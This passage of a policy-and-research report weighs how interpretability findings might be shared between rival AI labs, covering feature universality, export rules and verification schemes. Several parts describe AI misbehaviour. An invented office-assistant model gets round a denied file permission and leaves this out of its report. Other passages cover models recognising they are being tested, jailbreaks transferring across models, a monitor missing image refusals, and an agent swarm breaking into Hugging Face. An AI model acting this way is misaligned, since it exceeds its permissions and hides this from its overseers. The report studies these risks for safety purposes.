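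The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of the model's space each time. Suppose that region has four dimensions. One SAE might learn the feature vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another might learn (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature has a match, even though both sets span the same four dimensions.

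### Do different models have matching spaces?

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) made the first broad comparison of this kind. The researchers paired features that were active on the same tokens, then measured how well linear combinations of one model's vectors correlated with those of the other. A middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70 out of 1, while random pairs scored 0.009. Groups of related features were also similar across models. In two Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs.

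These scores describe only part of each space, because Lan and colleagues dropped feature pairs that responded to punctuation or shared no top word, typically keeping about 20%. The two Gemma models scored only 0.195 on a stricter measure based on the distances between features, though random pairs scored close to zero. The models in each pair also shared a tokenizer and came from the same developer, so they may have had similar training data.

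In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four models of about 1 billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.2, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of features. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as four separate dictionaries did. Features computed from Qwen3's activations explained 73.8% of the variation in Llama's, compared with 78.5% for features computed from Llama's own.

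Some of this agreement is built in, because the training rewards each model's features for reconstructing the other models. The labels are better evidence because they played no part in the training. A label that described a feature well in one model usually did so in the others. Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and attached a model from Tencent, another Chinese developer, with no loss of quality. But when they searched for abstract concepts reported in earlier interpretability papers, most of the candidate features failed their checks.

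The other study, *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026), connects models through a common space, with a small translator for each. Kim and colleagues trained nine probes, for refusal, toxicity and other properties of text, on translated activations from four models. They then attached a fifth model, OLMo 2, and applied the unchanged probes to it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.959 on OLMo 2, compared with 0.966 on the first four models. A natural language autoencoder made for a Qwen model could also describe translated activations from Llama.

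This success depended on choosing suitable models. Kim and colleagues first tested whether a simple map from each candidate model's activations to Llama's could match activations that came from the same text. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and the rest scored 5% or less.

### Do models use shared features in the same way?

Similar features don't imply similar reasoning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and truthfulness to 16 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared activations with a measure called centered kernel alignment:

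$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\ \|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ contain the two models' activations, with one row per problem and each column centred on zero. $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is close to 1 when problems with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was 66% accurate on other models, barely better than the 62.9% from always predicting the more common outcome. Deleting the information that such probes use changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers.

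Much of the high similarity in early layers must come from the design that all these models share. In a separate comparison, models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. The difference between early and late layers is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in nearly every pair of models.

Kim and colleagues saw a similar division when they passed activations from the lower half of one model to the upper half of another. The combined model chose the same next token as the second model 72% to 88% of the time, well above the rate at which the two original models usually agree. With Llama as the lower half and Qwen as the upper half, the output identified the model as Qwen. In *SharedSAE*, measures of what a feature does in one model correlated only moderately with the same measures in another, at about 0.5.

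The claim that different models share circuits is hard even to test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divides four standard tasks into 32 variants and looks for a circuit for each. Circuits found on one variant often failed in the same model on another variant of the same task. If one model has several ways of doing a task, it isn't clear which of them a second model would have to share for the claim to hold.

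Mathematics may be an exception. Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on maths problems that most of them solved than on those most failed, the reverse of the pattern in science. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models end up with similar ones. They came up with this explanation only after seeing the results, but it fits Ameisen and colleagues' argument that any model needs an intermediate step to recognise a sum.

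### What would a rival need to translate a vector?

In the drinks example, someone who knew the directions for tea and milk in both models could work out the rotation between the models and use it to translate coffee. Because A's coffee is 0.6 × tea + 0.8 × milk, B's must be 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6). Real activations need many more pairs. If the vectors have 8,192 numbers, a rival needs at least 8,192 independent pairs to determine a linear map completely, though fewer may give a useful approximation. Kim and colleagues attached OLMo 2, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, using activations from about 10,000 positions in texts that the other models had also processed.

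The same kind of map can carry a whole dictionary across, as Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They trained one map from model A's activations to model B's and another back again:

$$h_A \mapsto h_A P_{\uparrow} + b_{\uparrow} \qquad h_B \mapsto h_B P_{\downarrow} + b_{\downarrow}$$

To use A's SAE on model B, they translate B's activation into A's space, run the SAE there and translate the result back. All of this amounts to a new SAE for model B, whose encoder is $P_{\downarrow}W_{enc}$ and whose decoder is $W_{dec}P_{\uparrow}$, with adjusted offsets. (Chen and colleagues write activations as rows, so the matrices multiply from the right.)

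The translated SAE was clearly worse than one trained on model B from the start. But with Pythia models of 70 and 160 million parameters, further training brought it to high quality with 30–50% less computing power than training from scratch. Features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Similarly, a vector that makes Gemma answer in another language worked about as well after translation as before for some languages and hardly at all for others.

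A map between two models' activations can't supply what one of the models lacks. When Chen and colleagues used such a map to feed activations from Gemma 2 2B into the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, the combination predicted text worse than either model alone.

All of these methods need activations from both models, and a rival doesn't have a private model's activations. The table shows how a rival might get around this and what the developer would have to release. The first three routes are inferences from the methods above, and nobody seems to have tried them on a private frontier model.

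| Route | What the developer would have to release |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the activations, then fit a map | Decoder vectors and offsets, plus the strength of every active feature on each token of a public text |
| Pair features that respond to the same passages | Decoder vectors and activation values for example passages |
| Pair features with the same label | Decoder vectors and labels |
| Match the shapes of the two spaces without any pairs | A very large sample of activations, even without the text |

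The first route works because feature strengths, decoder vectors and offsets give an approximate activation for every token. If about 100 features are active on each token, 10,000 tokens require only a million strengths, which would fit in a small file. Anthropic published feature strengths for Claude 3 Sonnet but withheld the decoder vectors, so a rival could not reconstruct the model's activations to translate them.

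Pairing features by label looks easier but seems less reliable. Lan and colleagues tried pairing features by meaning alone, and it worked only in some cases.

The last route rests on work with text embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a whole passage for uses such as search. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took about a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts, and trained a translator between them without matched pairs. The training rewards translations that resemble the target model's embeddings, return to the original when translated back, and preserve the relations between passages.

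For many pairs of models, more than 95% of translated vectors were closer to the right passage's embedding than to any of thousands of others. Results were much less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, one pair's accuracy fell from 99% to 60% and another's from 84% to 1%.

Nobody appears to have done this with a frontier model's activations, or with dictionary vectors, which are far fewer and have a different distribution. But Jha and colleagues used translated embeddings to recover information about private emails, which is a good reason not to assume that unlabelled activations are unreadable. If a developer sent activations from its own test conversations without the text, a rival might eventually work out what the conversations were about. Scrambling the vectors with a secret matrix would also protect them less, because it leaves the similarities between them almost unchanged.

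### Does similarity reduce leakage?

If models learn the same concepts, a rival could find much of what is in a private dictionary by studying its own model. A lab gains very little from learning that Claude has features for Texas, sarcasm and Python errors if its own model has them too. Usama and Chang cite earlier evidence that overlap in training data is a cause of this convergence, so it should be greatest for concepts common on the public web, which American and Chinese developers both use.

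Universality, the tendency of different models to learn similar features, doesn't excuse a developer for leaking other facts about its model. Two models can have the same features and still differ in width, number of layers, or how often they suspect they are being tested.

Features with no match in another model could be valuable if they reflected private data or an unusual ability, but most of them probably don't. Suppose a rival translated a frontier model's dictionary perfectly and found matches for only 30% of its features. Two SAEs trained on the same copy of Llama 3 8B have no larger a share of matching features, so this result would not be evidence that the models differ. The unmatched features could depend on the random seed or the amount of data, describe a familiar region with different vectors, or have a match in another layer.

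Some unmatched features will still be real clues. The invented feature for cavitation damage on ferry propellers would be one if it came from maintenance records that only Northlake had bought. Before releasing a dictionary, a developer can look for such features by training several SAEs with different seeds, keeping the features that appear in nearly all of them, and searching for those in large open models at several layers. Any that are still missing deserve a closer look. A rival can search the open models too, but it can't train more SAEs without the private model, so it is likely to mistake many accidents of training for secrets.

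### Does similarity help a rival build stronger models?

The most direct evidence comes from *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues searched a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B for features related to toxic requests that their existing training examples didn't activate. Llama then wrote new examples to activate those features. Li and colleagues trained three models on these examples and tested how well each detected toxic requests, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

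| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.4 | 68.2 |

In another test, Qwen improved 1.6 to 5.1 points more with examples based on Llama's features than with examples based on its own. Qwen was already the better model at this task, so a lab with a strong model could apparently still gain something from a weaker model's feature dictionary.

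Only text moved between the models in this experiment, so keeping the vectors private wouldn't have prevented the transfer. Some of the gain probably came from having more examples of any kind, since methods that used no features also raised Llama's score, to between 44 and 59. Li and colleagues tested transfer between models only on toxic requests. They think features from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, and their early results in mathematics and programming support this.

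Universality makes a finding more useful to a rival, but it also makes the rival more likely to reach it alone. In the formula for competitive risk, the capability transfer score, $T$, rises while the counterfactual gain, $G_T$, falls, and the result depends on the smaller of the two. A translated deception vector might work in a rival's model with little change, but if the two models are that similar, the rival could find its own vector with a few thousand labelled examples.

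There are exceptions. A small institute may be unable to afford a large dictionary, so a saving of 30–50% matters more to it than to a leading lab. More importantly, a lab's model can have a feature without the lab knowing what that feature does. Any model trained on enough novels probably represents desperation, but few researchers would have guessed that strengthening it makes a model cheat at programming. Universality doesn't make this effect easier to guess, but once other labs know about it, they have reason to expect it in their own models.

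### How far do these results reach?

The studies mostly used small models. Those in *SharedSAE* have about 1 billion parameters, and the largest that Kim and colleagues connected has 14.8 billion. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is about 190 times as large as that one. Usama and Chang tested two models of around 70 billion parameters and found the same relation between similarity and difficulty as in smaller ones, which suggests that at least some of these patterns hold as models get larger.

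Frontier models could be more similar to each other than the models in these studies, or less. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, an influential idea from 2024, models become more alike as they grow because they are all learning to describe the same world. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, and frontier dictionaries are very large. Frontier models also go through long reinforcement learning on tasks that differ between developers. Most of the models in these studies had much less reinforcement learning, although *SharedSAE* did work with one chat-tuned version of Llama.

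Researchers could narrow this uncertainty without using anyone's private model by repeating the experiments on Kimi K3 and a similarly large open model from another developer. For now, it seems reasonable to assume that frontier models share most ordinary concepts, but unwise to assume either way about whether a particular pair can exchange vectors.

### How the scores change

The table applies the earlier scale under each kind of universality, assuming the rival is a leading lab. The ratings are judgements based on the assumption that the similarity between models extends to frontier models.

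| Output | Risk so far | Same algorithms (weak) | Matching representations (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for open models | Low | Low | Low |
| New finding about architecture or training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Broad list of safety-relevant concepts | Low | Low | Low |
| Tests of interpretability tools, auditing games | Low | Low | Low |
| Failed training method, open model | Medium | Medium | Medium |
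| Unpublished rate of a behaviour | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Labels from a private dictionary | Medium | Medium | Low for common concepts, otherwise medium |
| Decoder vectors alone | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Decoder vectors with feature strengths on public text | Medium | Medium | Medium, or high for a large amount of text |
| Map of one harmless behaviour | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Map of a whole model | High | High | High |

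Most scores stay the same. How often a model shows a behaviour is a fact about that model, so its similarity to other models doesn't matter. New findings and failed training methods become more likely to apply to the rival's model, but the rival would still need months to discover them. Decoder vectors shared by themselves stay at medium because they reveal the private model's width, whether or not anyone can translate them.

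The map of a harmless behaviour is safer to share if weak universality holds, because the rival could find the same procedure in its own model. Matching representations alone wouldn't make it safer, since the two models might still use them differently. The list of concepts would rise to a medium rating if it covered features for a training task instead of a broad range of safety concerns, because Li and colleagues have shown how to turn such a list into training data.

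Releasing vectors and feature strengths together is riskier than releasing either alone. With both, and enough text, a rival could rebuild a large sample of the private model's activations, translate them and train its own model to imitate them. This is speculative, but the developer can rule it out without hindering other researchers much by releasing the strengths and withholding the vectors.

Strong universality would affect safeguards more than competition, because jailbreaks found in an open model would be more likely to work on private ones. Lan and colleagues mention earlier work that found directions controlling refusal in 13 models, and Chen and colleagues note that people who design attacks on models have already exploited similarities between them. If jailbreaks did transfer to private models, the safeguards score for open tools would rise to high. Before releasing a tool, a developer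 can test for this by using the tool to look for jailbreaks in the open model and trying them on its own private one.

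## Who decides what is shared, and in what form?

Most interpretability results reach rival states without anyone deciding to send them, because developers publish them. Alibaba's researchers took a training method from OpenAI's paper on GPT-4's features, which OpenAI needed no export licence to publish. Sharing requires a separate decision only for what developers keep back, such as unpublished figures, vectors and maps of private models. Developers make most of these decisions, but governments are involved through export rules and, since 2026, official talks on AI.

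### What do export rules cover?

The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. They apply to technical information as well as goods, but exclude information that its owner has made public without restricting further distribution. A paper on a website and a sparse autoencoder that anyone can download therefore fall outside the rules. The rules also exclude the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, intend to publish in this case, and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. A draft sent to a foreign co-author or a conference reviewer is also exempt if the aim is publication.

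An American developer is freer to show a result to the whole world than to send it to one Chinese lab in confidence, because the export rules exempt material that is published or on its way to publication, and a confidential note is neither. Most unlisted technology can still go to most recipients in China without a licence, but the developer needs one if the recipient is on the Entity List of restricted organisations. The Commerce Department added the model developer Zhipu to that list in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. The rules also apply to a meeting in San Francisco, because they treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export.

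In January 2025 the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of the weights of private models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department's latest restrictions, from November 2026, concern chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

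It is unclear how a control on model weights would apply to a file that only describes them. A nearly complete circuit map would be the hardest case, since someone might be able to run it as a copy of the model. The US government changes its AI controls often, so a developer should check the current text before sending any unpublished file. Tests of dangerous abilities also need a check for nuclear secrets, because US law makes information about nuclear weapon design secret no matter who produces it.

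China controls technology exports mainly through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies and through its 2020 Export Control Law, which covers items with military uses. Exporters need a licence for anything on the restricted list. A 2020 revision of the catalogue added recommendation algorithms and several speech and language technologies. The 2025 revision had no entry for interpretability.

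China's data rules are more likely to affect an exchange. Companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Since March 2024, a company hasn't had to treat its data as important unless the authorities have told it to or publicly announced that the data is important. Data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains neither important data nor personal information. A Chinese lab could therefore send invented test sentences quite easily, but records of real users' conversations might need approval. Similarly, the US Justice Department has restricted American developers' commercial transfers of bulk sensitive personal data to China since April 2025.

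### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but didn't formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The first AI dialogue took place within the existing trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

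Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. The one item on AI in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November. The White House announced the same two things, but called AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

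Chinese commentary before the November exchange focused on those gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three likely subjects: defining serious risks and loss of control, settling which incidents to report and how quickly, and giving China and other countries a full part in discussions of AI governance.

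Bessent came closer to technical research when he said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But when he returned from the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, he emphasised an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government appears to have announced an exchange of testing methods. Gilad Abiri still treats developers' duties before release as a subject for the future in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), published after the meeting.

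None of these public accounts mentions interpretability or joint research on technical safety. If the testing exchange goes ahead, the protocols for auditing games and for checking interpretability tools would be good material for it, because they reveal little about anyone's private model.

The incident channel could also create demand for interpretability findings. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into an American hospital's computers. American officials would first want to know whether somebody had ordered it to. Evidence from inside the model that the agent had misread an ordinary task might be the most useful thing China could send, although the Americans would have trouble checking it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts and procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis and don't require strategic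 trust.

The channel will only help if people answer it. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends establishing regular contact in advance. Companies also need to be involved, since they hold the models and most of the findings. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, says the notification plan lacks private-sector involvement.

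### Fears of theft and containment

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their answers, a method called distillation. They said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. To an American official who believes the accusation, an exchange of safety research looks like another way for Chinese companies to obtain American technology.

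That worry is reasonable for training data and whole-model maps, but refusing to share a list of safety-relevant concepts would do nothing to stop distillation. The accusation matters more for its effect on trust, because few officials will want to defend even a harmless exchange with a company that their own government has accused of stealing.

China's main fear is containment. It has accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) expected Washington to tighten its controls further, which they thought would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Beijing could see a shared safety standard as a disguised way to slow China down while it is behind. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S.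 joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants the two countries to discuss globally applicable rules, which would give China a part in writing them.

Some American arguments for talks will make Chinese officials more cautious. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former officials valued the talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese lab would have good reason to consider this when deciding whether to describe a fault in its model.

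Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that models might become extremely powerful before anyone could reliably inspect them for hidden faults. He thought export controls on chips could help by giving the United States a lead over its rival. It could use part of that lead to make interpretability work before building the most powerful systems, whereas neither country would dare to slow down if both reached that point together. He thought even one year might determine whether reliable inspection was ready in time.

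The argument depends on the lead being long enough and on someone using it for interpretability. The gap between the best private models and the best open ones, many of them Chinese, may already be shorter than the lead Amodei had in mind. A company that is ahead also has commercial reasons to use its lead for something else. The controls also make Chinese cooperation harder to get. In a September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei again supported chip restrictions, while accepting that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

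Someone who accepts Amodei's argument can still support some sharing. A finding that helps a rival train stronger models shortens the lead, so on his view it should stay private. A better way to recognise deception barely shortens the lead, and if China is going to build powerful models anyway, the United States is safer if Chinese developers can inspect them.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over locks for nuclear weapons. These locks, called permissive action links, stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied forces had access to some of those weapons. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to be safe from unauthorised use too, so they let the Soviet Union know that the locks existed and roughly what they did, but kept the designs secret.

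Washington was less willing to share the locks later. It declined to give them to China in the 1990s. After 2001 it gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear sites, but again withheld the locks. Pakistan worried that an American-designed lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Americans disable the weapon.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this history in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and concluded that successful sharing depends on the complexity of the technology as well as the willingness to share it. A general description can be enough to pass on a simple safety device, but a complex one needs long technical discussions and hands-on help, which may expose how the weapons themselves work. Sharing a complex device is much more likely to succeed when scientists from the two countries have already built trust by working together. American and Russian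 weapons laboratories built such trust in the 1990s by cooperating for years on protecting nuclear material.

Interpretability results also range from simple to complex. A capable lab could start work after learning only that a linear probe can detect when another lab's model falsely reports finishing a task, much as the idea of a coded lock was enough to start work on one. A dictionary or circuit map of a private model is more like a lock built deep inside a warhead, because neither can be explained without explaining the design around it. The suspicion of sabotage also applies to interpretability tools. A Chinese lab would be wise to inspect an American monitoring tool before installing it, as would an American lab with a Chinese tool.

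The comparison fails in two respects. AI developers can demonstrate a method on an open model, which makes hands-on cooperation much safer for AI than it was for nuclear weapons in 1962, when nobody had a public warhead to practise on. But interpretability research occasionally makes models more capable, whereas a lock never made a bomb more powerful. The precedent supports sharing general descriptions of safety methods, but it can't be used to decide which findings count as safety methods.

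### Four ways to share a result

A developer that wants to tell a rival something can choose how much of the underlying material goes with it.

| Form | Who gets the material | How the rival can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Everyone | Repeat the work, if it uses an open model | Criminals and other states get it too |
| Private exchange | One lab or government | Ask questions and request more detail | The recipient may pass it on |
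| Trusted third party | An institute that both sides accept | Rely on the institute's report | The institute becomes a target for spies |
| Answers to agreed questions | Nobody outside the developer | Limited, without an inspector | Repeated questions can reveal a lot |

Open publication suits methods, definitions and negative results on open models. It keeps the exchange outside most of the US export rules and lets researchers everywhere look for mistakes. Private exchange limits who sees a result, but the rival is usually the reader the developer worries about most, so it mainly makes sense when the danger comes from a third party. For example, if a way of getting harmful answers works on both countries' models, the labs could warn each other and fix the weakness before criminals hear about it.

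A third party can examine things that neither side would send to the other. It might run an agreed test on a private model at the developer's own offices and report only the result. Finding a third party that both sides accept would be difficult, because China and the United States would each probably reject one that depended on the other's funding. Singapore is an obvious place to look, since it has already brought American and Chinese developers together to agree on research priorities.

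The fourth form also has a nuclear precedent. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a way to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. Detectors would measure the contents, and a device called an information barrier would hide the measurements and show the inspector only a green or red light for each agreed property. The three parties built prototypes but never put the system into regular use.

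An interpretability version might work like this:

1. The two sides agree on a definition of deception, a set of 1,000 prompts and a question, such as whether a deception probe is active on more than 5% of them.
2. The developer trains a probe on its private model. It then sends the other side a digital fingerprint of the weights and of the probe. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes but doesn't reveal what is in it.
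3. An independent inspector chooses the 1,000 prompts at random from a much larger collection, so the developer can't prepare for them.
4. The developer runs the test while the inspector watches, and the other side receives only "yes" or "no".

The fingerprint would stop the developer from switching to a better-behaved model halfway through. It wouldn't prove that the tested model is the one the developer sells to customers, or that the probe worked. The inspector could first test the probe on examples where the model is known to be deceiving someone. Even then, a "no" would be weak evidence that the model is safe, for the same reason that an inactive deception feature is. Agreed questions are more useful for comparing models, or for checking that a repair has removed a fault, than for showing that a model is safe.

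### Reviewing a mixed package

A real finding usually consists of several items, each with its own score. Suppose a Chinese company called Linxi has a private model that works as an office assistant. When a program denies it permission to open a file, the model sometimes finds another way to open the file and leaves this out of its report. Linxi's researchers prepare eight items for an American lab whose model may have the same fault.

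| Item | What it would give away | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One-page finding: a feature for "asking is pointless" becomes active before the model gets round a refusal | Very little | Send |
| Definition of that feature, with 200 invented test sentences | Nothing about Linxi's model | Publish |
| Recipe for a probe, demonstrated on an open model | Nothing about Linxi's model | Publish |
| Chart of how often the fault occurred in each of 14 weeks of training | The length of training and when each stage began | Replace with one sentence |
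| Forty records of internal tests | An unannounced product and the names of internal tools | Replace with six rewritten examples |
| Circuit map of one case, with numbered layers | The approximate number of layers | Replace numbers with "early", "middle" and "late" |
| Vector for the probe on Linxi's model | The width of its activations | Keep, and offer to answer agreed questions |
| Note that Linxi's monitor misses refusals that appear as images | A way past a working safeguard | Fix the monitor first |

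The reviewer scored each item on the four questions about leakage, capability transfer, safeguards and counterfactual gain. As first written, the package posed at least a medium competitive risk, depending on how much the 40 records revealed about Linxi's training. The note about images posed little competitive risk, but it was the most dangerous item for Linxi's customers.

Linxi's researchers suggest replacing the chart with the sentence "the fault roughly tripled after reinforcement learning began". The American lab would then know where to look, and the sentence gives away little because almost every leading developer uses reinforcement learning. A vaguer sentence, such as "the fault became more common during training", would be safe but nearly useless. The rate itself, the dates and the number of weeks stay in Beijing.

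A second reviewer, who hasn't worked on the project, then reads all the remaining material as one document. She notices that all six rewritten examples involve patient records, which the first reviewer missed because no example was a problem alone. An American reader could reasonably guess from the six together that Linxi is about to sell its assistant to hospitals, so the researchers change the setting of four examples to a shipping office and a school.

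After these changes, the competitive risk is low. The American lab can build its own probe, test its own model and look for the same feature. It does not receive the chart or most of the records, which would have helped it judge how solid the finding is. To check whether the probe works on Linxi's model, it can send its own test sentences and ask how many the probe classifies correctly.

Linxi's lawyers would have had to look at the original records too, since real conversations could contain personal information. The American lab can read the package without an export licence, but its reply is an export, so it needs to check the US rules if it sends back unpublished comments on how to improve the probe.

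### Small disclosures add up

Reviewing one package at a time leaves a gap, because a rival keeps everything it receives. Northlake, the invented American developer, might tell a lab abroad in March that its model registers that it is being tested on 10% of problems, averaged equally over 20 kinds of task. In June a different team reports an average of 8%. That team leaves out tasks involving cyberattacks, which it considers too sensitive, so its figure covers 19 kinds. Each note looks harmless. Together they give the missing figure:

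$$20 \times 10\% - 19 \times 8\% = 48\%$$

The rival now knows that Northlake's model recognises nearly half of its cyberattack tests, so those tests may be poor evidence of how the model behaves when it isn't being watched. If both averages are rounded to the nearest whole number, the hidden rate could be anywhere from 28.5% to 67.5%, but the rival can still see that it is much higher than the others.

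Agreed questions have the same weakness. If a rival can choose the thresholds, it can ask whether a rate is above 50%, then 25% or 75%, and keep halving the range. After seven answers it knows the rate to within one percentage point. The two sides should therefore fix the number of questions and their thresholds before the first answer.

Northlake could have caught the problem in June by keeping a record of everything it had disclosed and checking each new item against it. The record would have to include published papers, system cards and answers given in meetings, because a rival will read those too. This is harder for a government. It may see notes from several companies, none of which knows what the others have sent, and no company will want to give a full list of its disclosures to an official who also regulates it.

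Old disclosures also become more revealing over time, because a developer can't take back a file once a rival has copied it, and methods for reading such files, like those for translating text embeddings, keep improving. It makes sense to begin with the lower steps of release, such as definitions and labels, and to send vectors later only if the other lab shows that it needs them.

### What does caution cost?

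Waiting to share a finding also has drawbacks. Suppose Northlake takes three weeks to review each safety finding and replaces its best model every three months. The review alone takes up nearly a quarter of the time that the finding applies to the newest model. If the other lab's model has the same fault, the fault remains during those three weeks, and that lab's customers may include people in Northlake's own country.

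AI failures can easily spread beyond the company that caused them. Lim and Kok recount that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that developers around the world use to share models. Any other developer that runs large teams of agents would want to know what went wrong inside those models. A review that treated such a finding only as OpenAI's secret would put the company's interests ahead of those of everyone who uses the platform.

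Secrecy also makes the research worse. Because the tools and models were public, outside researchers were able to find faults in popular SAE benchmarks and show how easily attribution graphs can mislead. Fewer people check a private finding, and the lab that receives it may not know which parts to doubt.

Reviewers have a personal reason to be too cautious. Everyone will know who approved a note that later helps a rival, but if a reviewer blocks a harmless note and a lab abroad spends months rediscovering the fault it described, probably nobody will ever connect the two. A developer could correct for this by sharing low-risk items after, say, five working days unless somebody gives a written reason to hold them. Items that describe the private model in detail, or a safeguard that customers still rely on, should wait for a decision however long it takes.
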